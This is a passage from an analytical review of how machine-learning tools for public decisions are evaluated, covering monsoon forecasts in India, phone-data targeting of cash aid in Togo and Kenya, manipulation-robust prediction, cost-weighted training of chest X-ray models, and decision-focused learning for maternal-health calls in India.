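Across all the forecast villages, welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 52nd percentiles, and food consumption per person rose by an estimated 7%. Farmers who had received bad news gained the most, even though their estimated farm profits fell furthest. They earned about $80 more from other businesses, but that would replace only a fifth of the lost profit, so the trial does not fully explain why they were better off.

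This is good evidence that an accurate forecast of the rains changes planting, and some evidence that it improves lives. It is weaker evidence about the 2025 programme, in which the ministry relied on texts and gave at most four weeks' notice. In Telangana, staff from a research organisation that local farmers knew well delivered the forecast in person and followed it with a text.

### Decisions or incomes

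Aitken and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure whether forecasts change farmers' decisions, rather than rely on yields or profits from a single season. One season shows only one of the many ways the weather could have turned out, as the Telangana flood illustrates. A good forecast can reduce average income while making farmers better off.

In their example, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which comes one year in ten. Insurance would change these incomes to 81 and 16. The farmer's utility is the square root of income, so losing everything hurts much more than a moderate loss. Without a forecast, the farmer does best by not insuring, with an average income of 90 and an average utility of 9. If a forecast identifies the 20% of years when the chance of drought is 50%, the farmer can insure only in those years. Average income then falls slightly, to 89.7,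 but average utility rises to 9.3 because the farmer never ends a year with nothing.

The example is a good reason not to judge a forecast by one year's profits. But a changed decision is also a proxy, since a confident but wrong forecast would change decisions too. The change shows a benefit only if the forecast's probabilities are well calibrated, include what farmers already know, and reach people who understand them. Evaluators could avoid relying on either measure alone by following farmers over several seasons and recording consumption and debt as well as planting.

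### The 2026 season

In May 2026 the IMD launched its own system. Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, reports that the system combines existing weather models with AI to give probabilities every Wednesday for the monsoon's progress up to four weeks ahead. It covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) in 15 states and one Union Territory. M. Ravichandran, the government's earth sciences secretary, says in Informist Media's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states* that the department had never given a date for a particular district or block before.

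Blocks are far smaller than the squares used in 2025, so these forecasts could be much more useful if they are accurate at that scale. A minister put the error at around four days, but that figure does not show how accuracy changes from one to four weeks ahead, or how often the system gives false alarms.

On 15 May 2026, the IMD forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May, five days early (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*). It arrived late, during a developing El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often weakens the monsoon (Sangomla, 2026, *Monsoon 2026 has arrived*). Rainfall was 43% below normal in late June (Srivastava, 2026, *43% Less Rain*), but the shortfall had narrowed to 24% by 8 July (Governance Now, 2026, *Centre intensifies preparedness as El Niño threat looms*).

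These figures do not show how well the block forecasts did. The start of the rains in Kerala is a poor guide to the start elsewhere. The system also predicts only when the rains will arrive, not how much will fall, and both matter to farmers. Saha and colleagues describe how erratic June rain and weak local advice reduced the time that smallholders had to sow. A farmer who knew exactly when the rains would start could still have lost a crop to drought, just as some in Telangana lost theirs to floods.

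### Where these conditions are missing

India was an unusually good place to try this approach because the decision was known and the Telangana trial had already shown that farmers would change their planting in response to a monsoon forecast. Many AI tools serve several decisions that need different scores. For example, officials may use the same building-damage map to send inspectors and to approve demolitions. Masiwal and colleagues suggest applying their method to heat warnings and evacuations. Developers would first have to find out what officials can do with a forecast, how early they need it and which errors they can tolerate.

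The rains also start every year in every square, but six seasons were not enough to rank seven models. Aitken and colleagues suggest similar baselines for the first frost or the first hurricane of a season, which also recur. A catastrophic flood may come once in a lifetime, so a benchmark for a single town would have almost no cases. Researchers can combine records from many places, but they then have to assume that a model's errors in one river basin help predict its errors in another.

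India's rain-gauge records go back to 1901, and few poor countries have anything similar. Aitken and colleagues tested how much a long record matters by giving the evolving-expectations model fewer years of data. That model got worse, but the blend's performance fell only a little, perhaps because the AI forecasts made up for the missing history. This is encouraging for regions such as East Africa, but the researchers shortened only the evolving-expectations model's record. They still had 25 years of Indian gauge data to set the blend's weights and check its forecasts. A country with few working gauges could run the same AI models cheaply but would have much more trouble finding out whether the forecasts were right.

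## Cash aid for people predicted to be poor

Togo's government also had to act without good records in 2020, when COVID-19 lockdowns stopped many people from working. More than half of the country's roughly 8 million people lived below the international poverty line, but the government had no register of poor households, and its last census, in 2011, had not asked about wealth. In April 2020 the government launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi, and it later used satellite images and phone records to choose recipients (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022, *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*).

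### Ranking people by their phone records

The first phase paid about 510,000 people with informal jobs in and around the capital, Lomé. For three months, women received $22.50 a month and men $20. People registered by phone and received the money in phone-based accounts, so nobody had to meet an official during the pandemic.

For the second phase, the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. According to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021), hundreds of thousands of people received payments in this phase between November 2020 and August 2021.

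The cantons were chosen using an existing satellite model, trained on household surveys from neighbouring countries to estimate the relative wealth of every 2.4 km square. The researchers averaged these estimates for each canton.

A second model ranked the people. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) explains that phone companies record who called or texted whom, when, for how long and through which mast, as well as mobile data use and payments. Aiken and colleagues turned each subscriber's records into about a thousand numbers, such as how many contacts the person had and how often they called at night.

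The model also needed a label, the value it would learn to predict. In September 2020 the researchers surveyed 8,915 subscribers by phone. They could not measure consumption that way, so they used a proxy means test, which estimates a household's consumption from 12 facts about its members and possessions. The test explained 48% of the variation in consumption across Togo, but a version built for rural households alone explained only 17%.

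The researchers then trained a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, to predict the test score from phone use. The predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the scores. Novissi therefore ranked people by a rough prediction of their test score, which was itself a rough estimate of how much they consumed.

### How many poor people the model missed

The budget covered 29% of people in the eligible cantons, so Aiken and colleagues calculated how many of the poorest 29% each method would leave out. They also used an earlier survey that had measured consumption to simulate a national programme covering the same share of people.

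| Method | Poorest left out, rural programme | Poorest left out, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Registry of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Registry with a full means test | – | 37% |

Among 100 people in the rural programme, the phone model would select about 14 of the poorest 29, compared with 11 for the better geographic method and 9 for a random draw. Its other 15 payments would go to people outside the poorest 29, many of whom would still be poor.

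The phone model left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the geographic methods, but 9% to 35% more than the two registries in the national simulation. Togo had no such registry, and the 37% figure is based on the assumption that the means test is perfectly up to date, which is rarely true in practice.

The rural result probably overstates how well the phone model works, because the researchers judged every method against the same test score that the model was trained to predict. In the national simulation, where they judged by consumption, the phone model was only slightly better than targeting by geography. Paying agricultural workers did a little better than either.

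A test in Afghanistan gave similar results. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) examined how well phone records could identify households that an anti-poverty programme had already selected. The measure was AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random eligible household as poorer than a random ineligible one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a survey of the field, gives AUCs of 0.68 for phone data, 0.73 for household assets and 0.71 for consumption. The phone model's AUC in rural Togo was 0.70.

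Such a model also needs regular retraining. In Togo, when the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the poorest fell by between 10% and 14%, nearly as much as the phone model had improved on geographic targeting.

### People with no phone record

The 53% figure covers only errors among phone subscribers. In the 2018–2019 survey, 65% of adults in Togo owned a phone, and in rural areas 71% of men did but only 33% of women. The model could not score people without phones, who tended to be poorer. Households that gave the surveyors no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day on average, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

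Aiken and colleagues checked the model for unfairness between groups and found that it did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But they checked only households with phone records, so they could not count women who were excluded because they had no phone.

People could borrow a phone to register, but they needed their own SIM card, a voter card and enough literacy to work through the menus. About 40% of registered voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. If these rates applied equally to the poorest and were independent of the model's errors, the programme would have reached

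0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47 = 0.135,

or about 14% of the poorest voters. A perfect model would raise that to 29%, while getting everyone registered would raise it to 47%. The true figures depend on how the exclusions overlap, but, as with flood warnings, improving the prediction would solve only part of the problem. Another 27% of registrations came from SIM cards with no matching phone records, often probably because the cards were new.

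### The poorest, or those who gain most

Even a perfect ranking by poverty would not show whom a grant helps most. That depends on the treatment effect, which the hospitals with care-management programmes had not measured either. Suppose an agency can give a grant to only one of three households. The table shows what each would consume in a year without and with the grant.

| Household | Without grant | With grant | Gain |
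|---|---|---|---|
| A, an elderly widow | $400 | $480 | $80 |
| B, a couple who could expand a market stall | $600 | $750 | $150 |
| C, a family with a steady wage | $900 | $1,000 | $100 |

A is the poorest, followed by B and then C, but the treatment effect is largest for B, followed by C and then A. An agency that wants the largest total gain should choose B, but most people think an extra dollar matters more to someone with less. A common way to account for this is to measure welfare by the logarithm of consumption, which makes a dollar worth twice as much to a household that consumes half as much. The gains are then 0.18 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.11 for C, so B is still the best choice. If a dollar is instead worth four times as much to that household, the best choice is A.

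In the working paper *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) measured how often the two rankings differ in a real programme. GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, had made one-time payments of about $1,000 to poor households in rural Kenya. According to the paper's project page, the trial randomised 653 villages.

Nobody can observe the same household both with and without a grant. The researchers therefore trained a machine-learning method called generalized random forests on data from 4,749 eligible households. The method compares similar households that did and did not get the money. For each household, it predicted consumption without a grant and the gain from one. The researchers then compared the half predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most.

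Without a grant, people in the poorest half consumed 45% less than people in the half that gained most. But the grant raised household consumption by 64% more in the half that gained most than in the poorest half. Large households and those headed by middle-aged adults tended to gain most, while households headed by the young or the old were more likely to be poor. The households that gained most were also more likely to have applied for a loan in the previous year, which suggests they had uses for money they couldn't borrow.

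The 64% is a difference in household totals. The households that gained most averaged about six members and the poorest about three, so they probably gained no more per person than the poorest did. A large household may still be a good choice, because one grant helps more people. There was some evidence that the poorest gained more on an index of food security, which is closer to a per-person measure.

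The working paper concluded that choosing only the poorest was generally unattractive even for someone who strongly favoured redistribution. The published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), makes an exception for "extremely redistributive" preferences. The table below shows how the best choice changes with the weight given to poorer people, if half of the households can receive a grant. The first column is calculated from the study's welfare formula.

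| Value of $1 to someone who consumes $300 less | Share of the poorest half chosen | Share of the half that gain most chosen |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 26% | 100% |
| $1.35 | 54% | 68% |
| $9.50 | 91% | 35% |
| $90 | 96% | 29% |

Someone who gives poorer people a little extra weight would choose a mixture, and someone who gives them a lot would choose recipients almost entirely by poverty. Measuring how much a household gains doesn't determine how much that gain should count.

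The trade-off may also be smaller elsewhere. Haushofer and colleagues cite a study of cash transfers in Niger that found no evidence of one. Gains are also hard to predict. The simpler statistical methods the researchers tried on the Kenyan data greatly overestimated the gains of the households those methods selected. An agency would normally need a randomised trial before it could rank people by predicted gain, and a government facing a sudden lockdown has no time to run one. Ranking by poverty is more practical in an emergency, and it directs money to people many would want to help first even if they gained less.

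### Phone data as a measure of the programme's effect

If phone records can show who is poor, they might also show whether aid has made people less poor, without the cost of surveys. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, using a randomised trial within Novissi. J-PAL gives the sample as 49,083 people.

The surveys showed that the money improved recipients' food security, mental health and view of their own economic position. The researchers also applied machine learning to phone records to predict how well off recipients and non-recipients were at the end of the trial. Comparing these predictions did not show similar gains, although related methods had predicted differences in wealth and consumption between people in Togo.

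The earlier study helps explain both results. The places people called from were among the most useful data in the phone model. Location alone gave a correlation of 0.35 with the means-test score, compared with 0.41 for all the phone data. The model had learned how poorer and richer people differ rather than how one person's phone use changes as their life improves. A family that starts eating better after a grant still lives in the same village and calls from the same places, so a model that relies on location will give it much the same score as before.

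An official who monitored Novissi only through phone records could have concluded that it was failing and closed it. The survey answers also have weaknesses, because they were self-reported and people may have shaped them in the hope of more aid. But the survey measured food and mental health directly, while phone use is a much more distant proxy for them.

### When phone use decides who gets paid

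Once people know that phone use determines payments, they have a reason to change how they use their phones. Manheim and Garrabrant call this adversarial Goodhart. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites examples from ordinary poverty targeting. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. In Colombia, after local officials learned the eligibility formula, manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

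People were unlikely to have gamed the phone model when Novissi first used it, because the records came from March to September 2020, before registration opened. In a second round, people could have made fewer calls to look poorer. That would have made the ranking less accurate and harmed people who gave up calls they needed.

Lenders in Kenya already face this problem because they use phone data to decide who gets a loan. The same three researchers recount a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), they tested a rule designed to withstand gaming.

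Suppose a rule pays b for each text a person sends, and that sending e extra texts costs the person ½ce² in money and trouble. The person's net gain is

be − ½ce²,

which is largest when e = b/c. People therefore change a behaviour most when it pays well and costs little to change. If c were the same for everyone, the designer could simply subtract the same amount from every score. But some people find gaming easier than others, so the scores start to reflect skill at gaming as well as the characteristic the rule is meant to predict.

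Standard training chooses the weights that best fit how people behave when their behaviour doesn't affect whether they get aid. The robust method aims for the best fit after people have responded to the weights, so it relies less on behaviours that are easy to fake, even if they were good predictors in the original data.

The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks participants got a flat payment. In others the app paid them for a specific behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This let the researchers estimate how hard each behaviour is to fake. By these estimates, paying one cent per action would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. The online appendix of August 2026 lists estimates for more than 60 behaviours, and average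 call length is among the hardest to change.

In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomised whether the app used a standard or a robust rule and whether it revealed the formula. The robust rule for income gave about three-quarters less weight to texts sent than the standard rule did, but kept most of the weight on outgoing calls.

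The table shows the typical error across all the characteristics the app predicted. The error is the root mean square difference between what the app paid people and what they should have received.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, with no reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula revealed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

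A developer who compared the rules on the original data would have chosen the standard one. But once participants knew the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower. Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, revealing it increased error by 23%, while using the robust rule and revealing it increased error by only 9.3%. An agency that used the robust rule could therefore explain its decisions to applicants and lose much less accuracy.

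The robust rule reduced the damage from gaming but did not remove it. The experiment was also an easy test in some respects, since each rule used at most three behaviours, whereas Togo's model used about a thousand. For income alone, the difference between the two revealed rules could be due to chance. The phone data were weak predictors from the start, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income. The app mostly rewarded people for doing more, while an aid programme would reward them for appearing poorer. Participants responded less to penalties than to rewards, so gaming might be milder in an aid programme, but nobody tested that.

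Estimating how hard it is for people to game a rule also takes time. The researchers tried a faster method, asking 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses had a correlation of 0.30 with the experimental estimates. In simulations, a rule based on the guesses did much better than the standard rule at predicting income and almost the same at predicting intelligence.

### Imperfect aid now, or better aid later

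The best defence of phone-based targeting is that Togo had no better registry to use in 2020. In *Predictable Disasters*, Ghani and Gordon argue that agencies should judge machine learning in a crisis against current practice. By that standard, a model that misses 53% of the poorest is an improvement on one that misses 61%. Waiting also does harm, as when families in Bangladesh ate less well before their flood payments arrived.

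Choosing recipients can also be better than paying everyone. Aiken and colleagues calculated that dividing a $4 million budget equally among 154,238 registered people would give each about $26, while paying only 29% of them would give each recipient about $89. In their calculations, every targeting method produced more total welfare than equal payments if the agency chose the number of recipients well, and the phone model did best in the rural programme. But these calculations are based on how poor people are and do not include the differences in treatment effect that Haushofer and colleagues found.

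The case for using phone data is strongest in a short emergency. A permanent programme has time to build a registry, and if it relied on phone data, it would leave out the same people every year because they don't have phones. Aiken and colleagues recommend using phone data to supplement traditional methods, not replace them. An agency could use it to make the first payments quickly, then send staff to find people the phone records miss.

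It could also compare the model with simpler rules before paying for it. In the national simulation, a rule of paying agricultural workers would have left out slightly fewer of the poorest people than the phone model, and applicants would have found that rule much easier to understand.

After a natural disaster, the people who lose most may not be the poorest. Aiken and colleagues suggest training a model to find people whose consumption has fallen sharply. This may not work, because in their later trial the improvements from Novissi did not show up in phone data. But a disaster may change phone use much more than a small grant does. A simpler option is to use phone locations to find people who live in the affected area, though this would still miss anyone without a phone.

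## Putting the cost of errors into training: chest X-rays and health calls

Several of the repairs above, such as the hospital model's new label and GraphCast's new loss function, changed what training rewards. A natural next step is to weight each kind of error in training by the harm it causes, as the developer of flood model A might do. When researchers tried this on chest X-rays, it made the model worse. In an Indian maternal-health programme, a related method seems to have led to better decisions.

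### Costs during training or afterwards

If a doctor misses pneumonia, the patient may die, while a false alarm usually means an unnecessary follow-up. Suppose a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer can train a model in the ordinary way to estimate the probability of pneumonia, then use this ratio to set the decision threshold. The doctor should then act on any X-ray with a probability above 1%. Alternatively, the developer can use weighted training, which multiplies the loss on every pneumonia image by 99.

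Weighted training seems intuitively right because no model learns everything its data could teach it, so it should learn what matters most to the patient. Ordinary training penalises a missed pneumonia and a false alarm equally, and much of what the model learns may be distinctions that no doctor needs. Adjusting for the harm of each error only after training seems like an attempt to correct a model that has learned the wrong things.

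Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, call this reasoning the "aligned learning premise". Developers often rely on it, and weighting has improved results on some standard tests. But an earlier comparison cited in the paper found that including the costs of errors at all mattered more than whether they were included during training or afterwards. Autor and colleagues found cases in which including them during training did harm.

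### What weighting did to the X-ray model

The researchers used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with "no finding". They trained a neural network with 121 layers five times with the 99-to-1 weights and five times without. They then adjusted the outputs of the ordinary models for the costs. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the model gives pneumonia a probability of q, the adjusted output is

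99q / (99q + 1 − q).

A probability of 1% becomes 50%, and 5% becomes 84%. With more diagnoses, the method still multiplies each probability by its weight, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The researchers then tested both kinds of model on new images and scored them by the weighted loss. The ordinary models, after adjustment, had a lower average loss than the weighted models (0.749 compared with 0.805), even though weighted training is meant to minimise this score. The ordinary models did better in every run and after each of the 40 passes through the training images. The worst ordinary model had a loss of 0.755, still lower than the best weighted model's 0.796.

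The researchers repeated the test with the extra weight on other lung and heart conditions. They then tried a different type of network, a vision transformer, on everyday pictures from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections with 10 and 100 kinds of object. For these, they put the extra weight on the kind of object that was hardest to recognise.

| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ordinary training with later adjustment | Reduction |
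|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Later adjustment had the lower average loss every time. Infiltration was the only case in which the two sets of runs overlapped.

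The costs of errors still have to be taken into account at some stage. For pneumonia, ordinary models without adjustment did worse on the weighted loss than models trained with weighting. A hospital that ignored the costs would therefore be worse off than one that included them in training.

### Choosing an answer and learning to tell cases apart

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things that a loss function controls. It determines which answer scores best, given what the model has learned about an image ("choosing"), and how much the score improves when the model learns to tell images apart ("learning").

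Autor and colleagues prove that the best answer under the weighted loss is the adjusted probability in the formula above. So if both models had learned the same things about the images, they would have given the same answers after adjustment. The difference in their scores must therefore come from what they learned.

An invented example shows how weights can weaken learning. Suppose half of a set of 200 X-rays show pneumonia. A faint shadow divides the images into two groups of 100, with 80 pneumonia cases in one and 20 in the other. At first the model hasn't learned to use the shadow, so it gives every image a 50% probability of pneumonia. The weights are 1.98 for pneumonia and 0.02 for healthy lungs. This keeps their ratio at 99 to 1 and their average at 1, so weighted and unweighted training start from the same loss.

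| What the model does | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 50% for every X-ray | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Gives the best single answer for every X-ray | 0.693 (answer: 50%) | 0.056 (answer: 99%) |
| Gives the best answer for each group | 0.500 (answers: 80% and 20%) | 0.048 (answers: 99.7% and 96.1%) |

With weighted training, the model can remove 92% of its loss by answering 99% for every image, whatever it shows. Learning to recognise the shadow then lowers the loss by only 0.008. With ordinary training, recognising the shadow is the only way to improve, and it lowers the loss by 0.193.

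Training changes a network in small steps, and the slope of the loss sets the direction of each step. A discovery that barely lowers the loss therefore has little influence on the network. Making all the error weights in the loss larger wouldn't help, because developers would normally have to shrink the steps to compensate.

The account is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly, since they measured the models' performance rather than how strongly the loss rewarded learning. The theory also does not always predict weaker learning. Autor and colleagues note that the weighted loss rewards learning more strongly at extreme probabilities. In the two-diagnosis example, this happens when the chance of pneumonia is below 1%. Only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, so the true probability for most of them was probably very low, and it is hard to predict which effect would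 be larger.

A simpler possible explanation is that heavy weights make training depend on fewer images, so accidental features of those images have more influence. Autor and colleagues reject a version of this idea because, if it were true, ordinary models would do better even without adjustment, and they did not. But this comparison doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because an unadjusted model doesn't account for the costs and would score badly on the weighted loss however much it had learned.

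Earlier work supports the broader claim that the loss function affects what a model learns. Caplin, Martin and Marx varied the loss function of a pneumonia model and found that its learning changed much as a person's might if learning took effort.

### How much the X-ray result matters

A lower weighted loss means better probabilities, but patients are affected by the final diagnosis. When the researchers scored the diagnoses, giving 99 times the credit for a correct diagnosis of pneumonia, later adjustment scored 0.309 and weighted training scored 0.292. For an enlarged heart and for infiltration, the averages were the same to three decimal places. If pneumonia was as rare in the test images as in the training images, there were only about 55 cases, and a few of them could noticeably change the pneumonia score.

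No patients took part, and the labels came from an automatic process, not from new examinations. The researchers chose an extreme ratio, 99 to 1, and do not report milder weights on a single disease. They did try weighting every class by its rarity, and later adjustment again did better, with a loss 3.7% lower.

The effect also seems to depend on the number of possible answers. Autor and colleagues report that earlier work found a real but small effect in the same direction for a model that only had to separate pneumonia from everything else. They suspect that the problem grows with the complexity of the task. Their analysis leaves out decisions made in sequence, such as those that health workers in the Indian programme have to make.

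### Which mothers get a call

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers through its mMitra programme. The messages last a minute or two and match the stage of the pregnancy or the age of the baby. About 90% of the women live below the international poverty line, and 22% drop out within three months of joining. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening and to sort out problems, but they have time to reach only a few each week.

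ARMMAN counts a woman as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe how the software chooses whom to call:

1. A neural network uses facts from registration, such as age, education and income, to predict how likely a woman is to be engaged next week. It makes four predictions, covering women who are engaged now and those who are not, with and without a call.
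2. A formula turns the four predictions into a priority score called the Whittle index. Imagine offering the planner a reward for each week in which nobody phones this woman. The index is the smallest reward that would make not calling as good as calling, so it is high for women whose future listening would benefit most.
3. Health workers call the women with the highest scores.

In two-stage learning, developers train the network to predict what women will do and apply the formula afterwards. Decision-focused learning uses the same network and formula but trains through all three steps. For each version of the network, the software works out who would get a call and uses past records to estimate how much those women would have listened. Training then changes the network to increase that estimate. A ranked list changes in jumps, so the software uses a smooth approximation in which small changes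 in the predictions have measurable effects.

An invented example shows why this might help. Suppose there is time for one call, and the figures are percentage points added to a woman's chance of listening.

| Woman | Actual gain from a call | Predicted by model 1 | Predicted by model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 22 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 25 |

Model 1's predictions are off by 4 points on average and model 2's by almost 17. But the call would go to B under model 1 and to A, who gains more, under model 2. Model 1 would score better under two-stage learning, and model 2 would score better under decision-focused learning.

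In earlier computer tests, reported in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), two-stage learning also had the smallest prediction error but consistently led to worse decisions.

### The field trial

Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023), in *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*, ran what they describe as the first large field study of decision-focused learning. They randomly divided 9,000 women into three groups of 3,000. One group got no calls from health workers. In each of the other two, health workers called 300 women a week for six weeks. The researchers chose whom to call using two-stage learning in one group and decision-focused learning in the other. Everyone continued to receive the automated messages, and the researchers followed all three groups for another four weeks.

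Listening usually declines over time, so the researchers added up the weeks of engagement each group lost compared with its starting level. The group without calls lost 1,765 weeks. The table also shows how well each network predicted women's behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the calls had no effect.

| Measure | Two-stage learning | Decision-focused learning |
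|---|---|---|
| Lost weeks prevented | 181 | 560 |
| Reduction compared with no calls | 10% | 31% |
| p-value compared with no calls | 0.48 | 0.024 |
| Average prediction error, all women | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Average prediction error, highest-priority women | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Share of highest-priority women it identified | 22% | 41% |

The decision-focused network predicted worse overall but slightly better for the women who most needed a call, and it found nearly twice as many of them. Its 1,800 calls prevented 560 lost weeks, or roughly one for every three calls, with the largest gains among women who had been listening least.

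These figures support the idea that a less accurate predictor can produce better decisions, but don't firmly establish it. Each p-value compares one of the methods with making no calls, and neither compares the two methods directly. If the direct comparison is about as noisy as these two, its p-value would be roughly 0.12, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

Verma and colleagues found a significant difference in one direct comparison. After a call, women chosen by decision-focused learning listened to an average of 17 more seconds of each message, compared with 7 more seconds for women chosen by two-stage learning. But these gains are measured against each woman's own listening before the call, and some women whose listening had recently dipped would have recovered anyway.

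The list of highest-priority women is also only an estimate, which the researchers worked out after the trial from a few weeks of each woman's behaviour.

Another weakness of the original statistics was that standard tests assume the women's results are independent. With a fixed number of calls, choosing one woman means passing over another, so the results are not independent. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that allows for this dependence. The method compares the women each system called with women in the control group whom that system would have called.

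Over the whole trial, the researchers could not show that calls chosen by two-stage learning helped on average. The evidence that decision-focused learning helped was borderline, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval around zero. About 60% of each group eventually got a call, which makes careful selection matter less. For women called in the early weeks, decision-focused calls had a clear benefit. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between the women, early calls chosen by two-stage learning also had a significant benefit, so the contrast between the methods is less sharp than it appears from the original p-values.

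Another reason for caution is that two-stage learning evidently does not always perform as poorly as it did in the second trial. *Decisions and Deployment* reports that in an earlier trial of 23,003 women, the method reduced lost engagement by 32%, about as much as decision-focused learning did later. Calling women in turn, without a model, reduced it by only 5%. The two trials enrolled different women, so their percentages are not directly comparable. ARMMAN adopted the decision-focused version, and by 2024 its call-scheduling software had served about 350,000 women.

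### From listening to health

Both systems aimed to increase listening, which is itself a proxy. A woman can play a message for 31 seconds and ignore the advice, or follow the same advice after hearing it elsewhere. ARMMAN had some earlier evidence that regular listening improves mothers' knowledge and care. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the extra listening prompted by calls has the same effect.

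They enrolled 34,453 women in three monthly cohorts and randomly assigned half of each cohort to a group in which decision-focused learning chose whom to call. In the other half, the software listed the women it would have chosen, but nobody called them. Interviewers who did not know which group a woman was in later surveyed about 1,550 women who had given birth since the calls. The main results cover the first two cohorts.

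| Survey result | No call | Call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Gave a birth weight of 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

More women taking calcium would be a real gain, and it is much closer to a health outcome than listening to the calls is. Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three differences as statistically significant, but the one for iron does not meet the usual 5% standard. Of the 22 survey results they report, about one would appear significant at that standard by chance. The other 19 results, including knowledge of which pill prevents anaemia, showed no clear difference.

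The birth-weight result is hard to interpret. Dasgupta and colleagues treat it as a sign that mothers know an important fact about their baby. But 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew the weight, and the scoring counts only weights of at least 2.5 kg as correct. A mother who accurately reported 2.2 kg would apparently score zero. The question may therefore have measured how heavy the babies were rather than what their mothers knew. Birth weight would also be an important outcome if the calls had affected it.

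The two groups in the survey also differed in that the group with calls included only women who had answered the health worker's call, about three-quarters of those chosen, while the control group included women who might not have answered. Women who answer the phone may be more likely to take their supplements. The researchers matched women by priority score, but that may not remove this difference.

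The third cohort showed no significant difference on any of the three questions. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that these women were already listening more, so the calls had less effect. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The study also compares calls with no calls, so it cannot show whether decision-focused learning improves health more than two-stage learning would. *Decisions and Deployment* concludes that better engagement "translates directly" into healthier behaviour, a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

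### Why the results may differ

The two studies tested different methods. The X-ray study gave every pneumonia image the same extra weight, whether it was obvious or ambiguous. The health-call study used decision-focused learning, which rewards a prediction only if it leads to a better list of women to call. The X-ray result is therefore a reason for caution about fixed weights, but it doesn't show that every way of accounting for decisions in training will fail.

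With perfect predictions, both ways of training would lead to the same decisions in both studies. The choice between them matters because real models make errors, and the training method affects where those errors occur.

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) illustrates this with two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, summarised by a number x. Which route costs less changes at about x = 1. The straight line that best fits the cost data puts the change at about x = 4, while a line that fits much worse puts it in nearly the right place. Because the true relationship is curved, any straight line will be wrong somewhere. Training for the decision moves the errors to values of x where they don't affect the choice of route.

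A richer model could follow the curve without this trade-off. Training for the decision could then be a disadvantage, because it discards information. For example, it treats routes that cost 5 and 10 alike if both are worse than the alternative, even though the difference between them could help the model learn the shape of the curve.

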